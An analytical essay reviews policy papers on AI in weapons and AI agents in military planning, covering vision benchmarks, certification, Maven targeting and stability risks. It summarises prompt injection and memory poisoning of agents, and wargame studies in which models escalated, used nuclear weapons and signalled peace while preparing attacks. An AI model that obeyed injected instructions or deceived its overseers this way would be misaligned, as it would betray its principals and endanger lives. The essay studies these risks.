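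Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the test from questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three close variants. A model counted as reliable on a group only if it answered all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was reliable on 98.3% of the mathematical and rule-following groups, 90.1% of the spatial groups and 90.2% of the groups that depended on vision.

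Visual perception remains the main weakness, accounting for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. Most often, a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. The models also repeatedly struggled with partly hidden objects, which matters for weapons because soldiers try to stay hidden. More computing time didn't help much. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon spent more effort on reasoning, its reliability rose by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

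Other tests from 2026 also suggest that perception is a weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models originally tested failed the same 16% of items, and counting was the hardest skill. If different models make the same errors, using one to check another's choice of target will catch fewer errors than one might hope.

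The results also complicate the horizontal axis of Cummings's chart. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly on a single attempt and 97.5% correctly on all four attempts, so nearly all of its errors were ones it made every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from repeated errors and half from variation between attempts. A repeated error is easier to find on a test range, but every weapon running the same model would make it.

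None of these tests used battlefield images, and most weapons would use specialised vision software rather than a chatbot. A small drone might also have to use a small model. The weakest one in the Google study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was reliable on only 4.1% of the visual groups. Cummings is wrong about what the best models can calculate, but she still has good reason to doubt their vision.

### Certification, control or a ban

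Cummings concludes that armed forces should test weapons far more thoroughly before using them, which she calls "meaningful human certification". She argues that people cannot supervise a weapon in flight because it moves too fast, so they must exercise their judgement beforehand. She wants governments to build physical test ranges, share the cost with companies and agree on detailed test protocols. The United States has cut its staff for testing AI, so she looks to the UN, NATO and other interested countries to take the lead.

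She considers a ban on AI in weapons impractical because the same technology runs smart-home devices and plans airliner routes. This is a good argument against banning the technology, but few people propose that. States can ban a particular use, as they did when they prohibited chlorine as a weapon while still using it to purify drinking water. She also points to the countries that stayed out of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, although most states joined it.

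In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) argues that governments should prohibit generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can predict when it will produce false outputs. In her GCSP paper, published a few months later, she cites this work and calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons, but recommends testing "rather than outright bans". The two positions are consistent if she wants a moratorium on generative AI and testing for other AI. She does not say so in the GCSP paper, and someone who read only that paper would probably think her more permissive than she is.

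The US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the work. The US Navy will want to use autonomous weapons, so testing them suits it better than a ban, which is a reason to read the paper's argument against bans with some care. The funding hardly explains the paper's criticism of generative AI, which is unwelcome to anyone trying to sell or deploy it.

The centre, in its submission, and Cummings both observe that war is becoming too fast for people to follow, but they draw opposite conclusions. The centre wants states to limit weapons so that people can still control them, and to prohibit those that cannot be used lawfully. Cummings largely accepts the speed and wants people to certify weapons in advance, although her conclusion also asks for "meaningful human oversight" without explaining how this would work.

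Certification tests are a better way to answer some questions, such as how often a weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, than relying on an officer with a few seconds to decide. But they can't settle whether destroying a particular tank is worth the risk to a bus that has just stopped beside it, because that depends on facts nobody has at the test range. The law of armed conflict requires someone to weigh that harm for each attack.

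Testing also has a statistical limit. If a weapon passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only in conditions like those on the test range, and an enemy will look for different ones. Developers in Ukraine also produce new prototypes every few months, according to Jolivet, and each significant change to the software would require new tests.

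Jolivet's forecast suggests that the case for human control may differ between weapons. He expects small attack drones to become mostly or entirely autonomous, because they need speed and fly through largely empty space, while large, expensive drones will probably keep their human pilots. On the ground, where a robot might have to tell fighters from civilians in a ruined city, he thinks speed matters less and judgement more. He imagines operators controlling such robots through brain-machine interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands, and suggests that distance from danger might help them decide calmly. He describes the paper as speculative, and a calm operator can still suffer from automation bias. But it is fair to object to Cummings that some weapons are slow enough for a person to supervise, such as a drone that circles for half an hour before attacking.

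### Outside responses

These papers have drawn little public criticism. Scholars cite Geneva Paper 34 in passing, and there seems to be no detailed published reply to Cummings's GCSP paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted her call to prohibit generative AI in weapons as a position paper, which brought it to a larger technical audience. In *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a 2025 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, Mantellassi and Madziwa thank Jolivet for comments on a draft. Mantellassi also co-wrote the Ukraine paper with Rickli, so the acknowledgement is more a sign of personal contact than of independent interest in Jolivet's work.

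The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, has separately raised Cummings's objection that generative AI is unreliable. It argues that the public dispute over human oversight of military AI distracts from a more basic problem, that generative AI invents things and copes badly with situations unlike its training data. The institute says accuracy is often around 50%, but that figure means little without a named task, since the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered at least 95% of the questions correctly on a single attempt.

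## AI agents in military decisions and their effect on stability

Staff officers sort intelligence, compare plans and draft orders, and this work does much to determine who gets attacked in a war. In Geneva Paper 37, published by the GCSP on 23 April 2026, Rickli and Knappe examine what will happen if armed forces hand more of it to AI agents. They expect agents to speed up the work, but consider today's agents so unreliable and so easy to attack that in military use "any deployment may come at the cost of security".

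### What makes a system an agent

Rickli and Knappe distinguish autonomy from agency. A system is autonomous if it can act and decide on its own. Agency is the degree to which it can adapt and achieve complex goals in complex surroundings with little supervision. An air-defence gun that fires at any incoming missile is autonomous but has little agency, because it can do nothing else. In current systems, people still set the broad goals.

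The paper's model of an agent has four parts. A perception module collects data from documents, cameras or other sensors. A cognitive module, usually built around a large language model, breaks the goal into smaller tasks and chooses the next one. An action module carries out that task through software or a machine, and a learning module adjusts the agent's later behaviour based on the results. An agent responsible for a brigade's fuel might read the stock reports, find that a depot will run out in two days and book a convoy. If the convoy arrived late, the agent would allow more time for that road in future. A chatbot could also write a delivery plan, but only after someone had noticed the shortage and asked for one.

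There is no universally accepted definition of an AI agent, so companies can sell ordinary chatbots as agents, a practice known as agent washing. The paper cites an estimate by Gartner, a market research firm, that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents offered real ones.

### Military uses and their timing

Rickli and Knappe sort military uses of AI agents by function. As an analytical enabler, an agent helps commanders understand a situation and plan. As a force multiplier, it lets existing forces do more, for example by updating the software of old aircraft. As a disruptor, it changes how a conflict works, for example through automated propaganda. They then estimate when each use might arrive.

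| Timing | Analytical enabler | Force multiplier | Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated since 2024 | Some abilities in controlled experiments | Partly autonomous cyberattacks | Malware that adapts to a limited extent |
| Plausible in 1–3 years | Better awareness of the battlefield, automated planning, decision support, wargaming | Writing military code, fully autonomous cyberattacks | Autonomous influence operations |
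| Speculative, beyond 3 years | None listed | Weapons that agents run for whole missions, agents for physical defence, closer human–machine teams in combat | Fully adaptive malware, decentralised swarms, biological risks |

The paper's table gives no probabilities, and "plausible" is a weak claim. The paper also doesn't make clear how a fully autonomous cyberattack differs from fully adaptive malware, which it expects to come later. But it is more cautious about weapons than many manufacturers are. It says that fewer than 1% of Ukraine's drones used AI in 2024, though those that did were reportedly up to four times as effective as the rest, and it cites Cummings's doubts about generative AI in weapons.

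### Shortening the planning cycle

The Pentagon is pursuing AI agents most openly for planning. Rickli and Knappe write that a traditional military decision cycle takes 24 to 72 hours. They describe it as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a model from the American strategist John Boyd.

When a headquarters learns, for example, that an enemy brigade is moving towards a river, officers collect drone footage and reports and work out which of them show the same vehicles. AI agents could merge this material as it arrives. The staff then estimates what the enemy intends and drafts a few responses. Agents could draft many more, with one agent playing the enemy while others look for flaws, and then rank the results. Once the commander has chosen a plan, agents could write the orders for each unit, check fuel and ammunition, and watch for signs that the plan is failing.

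Most of the time saved would be staff time. If 36 hours of a 48-hour cycle go on staff work and 12 on the commander's deliberation, agents that did the staff work ten times faster would cut the cycle to 15.6 hours. Deliberation would then take up 77% of the cycle instead of 25%, so speeding it up further would require cutting the commander's time to think. The commander would also be choosing among options that agents had written, using information that agents had selected, and careful deliberation can't fully make up for that.

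The main American project of this kind is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, hired Scale AI to build a planning system in which agents run wargames and refine proposed courses of action. Scale AI is also developing agents that alert staff to anomalies. Rickli and Knappe base their account on the contract announcement, press reports and Scale AI's own publication, which describe Thunderforge's purpose but not the quality of its plans. They also give no measurements of how much planning time agents have saved, and they note that the need to connect agents to classified systems will probably delay their use.

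### Maven in the Iran war

The United States reportedly used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to select targets in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Rickli and Knappe, who cite the Washington Post and the think tank Chatham House, Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which proposed hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. US forces struck around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

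At one target every 86 seconds, seven officers working round the clock could have spent ten minutes on each, so the pace alone does not show that nobody checked the targets. It matters more whether the officers could see the evidence behind each proposal and felt free to reject it, and both remain unclear from public accounts.

Claude's role is disputed. Maven is widely reported to have included the model, but the model's contribution to any particular strike is much less clear. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike, and had said that a person makes the final decision. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, which Newsweek published in November, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence,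 ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by then. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Rickli and Knappe do not discuss the Minab strike, and they state too definitely that the language model itself proposed the targets. They present Maven as a system that agents might extend, so the case is better evidence about decision support than about agents.

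### Routes to instability

Strategic stability means that rival states have little incentive to strike first or escalate a crisis. Rickli and Knappe think the race to adopt AI agents could undermine it. The US government's 2025 AI plan describes a race for global dominance, and China aims to lead the field by 2030. If a general believes that a rival will soon plan in an hour what now takes two days, careful testing begins to seem optional. Rickli and Knappe doubt that being first is such an advantage, because an army that rushes may acquire new weaknesses while its rivals learn from its mistakes.

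Faster planning also leaves less time to find out whether an alarming report is true. A government has more reason to attack first if it expects to be attacked before it can respond. But agents could also give leaders more time to talk to the other side by exposing a false alarm within minutes. According to the paper, better early warning could also deter an attack. The effect on stability therefore depends partly on whether leaders use the time saved to think or to act sooner.

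An enemy could also take control of an agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Attackers can also plant false information in an agent's memory. Rickli and Knappe cite a study in which researchers exploited the trust between agents to compromise every multi-agent system they tested. An agent that collects intelligence from hostile websites could therefore pass an enemy's instructions to a planning agent that never goes online.

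Restricting what agents can see and do makes them safer but less useful. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advise organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and warn against giving agents broad access to sensitive data. This advice is hard to apply to military planning, because an agent needs sensitive data such as troop locations to plan an operation.

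Agents can do damage without any attacker, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. If each step in a task is 99% reliable, errors are independent and nobody checks the work, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is about 61% (0.99^50). If a check after each step caught and corrected nine in ten errors, the chance would rise to about 95%. Rickli and Knappe hope that agents will check one another this way, but the gain would be smaller if the agents shared the same weaknesses, as models did in the vision tests.

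The paper compares such cascades to the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs amplified a sudden fall and shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. Unlike those losses, a missile strike cannot be reversed.

### Escalation in simulated crises

The paper's most alarming evidence comes from experiments in which language models played national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model control eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and a separate model summarised the consequences. All five models showed some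 form of escalation, often suddenly, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so Payne could see when a model was bluffing. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

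The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model gave in or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines had a large effect on win rates. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. These percentages rest on few games. Payne's totals imply that GPT-5.2 played four games without a deadline and eight with one, and that Claude played six of each. Still, the change matters for testing AI military advisers, because a model that looks passive in an open-ended exercise may recommend nuclear strikes when time is short.

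Both studies have important limits. Rivera and colleagues say their prompts probably influenced the results and that the findings are not strong evidence of how such agents would behave in general. The models they tested also date from 2023. In Payne's game, every contest produced a winner, which may have discouraged compromise, and the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents. Neither experiment included human players for comparison, but Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

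Rickli and Knappe infer that governments using such models could copy the models' biases and take more risks. They also say researchers should test agents in realistic wargames and try to reduce the bias before judging whether to deploy the agents. Unlike the simulated countries, a real minister could reject a model's advice, but automation bias weakens that safeguard, particularly in a crisis.

### The cost of Operation Spider Web

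Cheap autonomous weapons could also favour attackers over defenders. Rickli and Knappe cite Operation Spider Web, in which Ukrainian drones damaged dozens of Russian aircraft, including strategic bombers, in June 2025. They put the damage at an estimated $7 billion and the ratio of cost to damage at between 1:50,000 and 1:100,000.

These figures imply that the operation cost only $70,000 to $140,000. That might have paid for the drones, but probably not also for the intelligence, the planning and the work of getting the drones close to the airfields. If the whole operation had cost $10 million, the ratio would have been 1:700, which is still an extraordinary return, so the argument holds without the higher ratios.

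AI's role in the operation is also uncertain. The paper mentions only an allegation that some of the drones used AI trained on images of Russian planes and museum pieces to find weak points on the aircraft. The operation is weak evidence about AI agents, but it does show that cheap drones can threaten strategic bombers, which matters for stability because some of these aircraft can carry nuclear weapons.

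### Testing the forecasts

The forecast for cyberattacks is better supported than most. In April 2026 Rickli and Knappe wrote that nobody had yet reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, but they considered such attacks plausible within one to three years. The UK AI Security Institute had just found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems on its own, though the Institute was unsure whether it could do the same to well-defended ones. In November 2025 Anthropic had reported that Chinese actors used agents in an espionage campaign against 30 organisations around the world.

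Neither finding shows that agents can beat alert defenders without human help. Some experts cited in the paper argue that attackers may also be slow to switch to agents, because their current methods already work and pay well.

The authors' fear of "weapons of mass disinformation" is harder to test. They expect agents to profile people and to write and spread personalised messages without human help, which could have dramatic consequences for democracies. They also worry that networks of agents could create a false impression of public consensus.

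Cheap production alone does not mean that many people will change their minds, and the authors accept that the effect will depend on countermeasures and the resilience of societies. Their forecast for biological risks is also hard to assess. They place these risks more than three years away because misuse would still require specialised expertise, suitable facilities and a way around existing controls.

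Some of the paper's broader forecasts come from companies with an interest in them. Rickli and Knappe cite a prediction from Gartner, which sells advice on technology, that agents will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. They cite an article by Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's founder, for the view that agents are increasingly seen as decisive in war. They also cite Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) four times, including for the claim that the first military to adopt agents effectively could gain a significant advantage. Scale AI, as the Thunderforge contractor, benefits if governments believe this, and the belief encourages the race that Rickli and Knappe warn about.

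The paper balances these claims with evidence of failure. In one experiment it cites, researchers staffed a simulated company entirely with agents, and the best agent completed only 25% of its tasks. This 2025 result is probably out of date. The paper also cites METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, for the finding that the length of programming tasks models can complete had been doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, task length would have grown eightfold between March 2025 and December 2026. The ability to complete longer tasks does not guarantee reliability, which the paper says had improved only modestly.

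Other judgements are hard to check. About a dozen notes cite discussions with or comments from Martin Dion, a senior vice president at BCV Bank, on subjects including malware, drone swarms and the limits of the escalation studies.

### Recommendations and responses

Rickli and Knappe recommend that governments set conditions for buying AI agents, share information about them, and set rules for delegation and human oversight. They want armed forces to attack their own agents to find weaknesses, test them in simulations and physically, and adapt their doctrine. They also recommend that policymakers agree on definitions and standard tests, and monitor incidents. They consider a ban on agents in autonomous weapons possible if such weapons cannot meet legal requirements, but unlikely in the current political climate. They see the GGE mainly as a place to build confidence and develop shared terms.

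This is sensible advice, but it doesn't identify any decisions that governments should never delegate to agents. The paper warns that losing control of agents in nuclear command systems could be catastrophic, but calls only for further study of that use. A commitment to keep agents out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons would be easier to state than a general rule on oversight, though hard to verify. The paper also calls for operators and agents to build trust, despite its warning about over-reliance. It would be better for operators to trust an agent only as far as its test results justify.

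The paper seems to have drawn little detailed public response so far. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists it among publications on AI. The Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares had earlier published a broader criticism of agentic warfare, *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, in June 2025. The essay calls the idea that agents alone will determine the outcome of wars "a form of technological mysticism", because war also depends on judgement, culture, politics and ethics. Rickli and Knappe cite the essay only on the value of diplomatic forums, though they share its concern about systems that people do not understand.

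The UN's disarmament research institute has since published its own study, *Agentic AI and International Security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which examines what AI agents can do, their risks to peace and possible safeguards. The overlap with Geneva Paper 37 shows that the subject is attracting attention in Geneva, but not that the GCSP's paper prompted the UN study.
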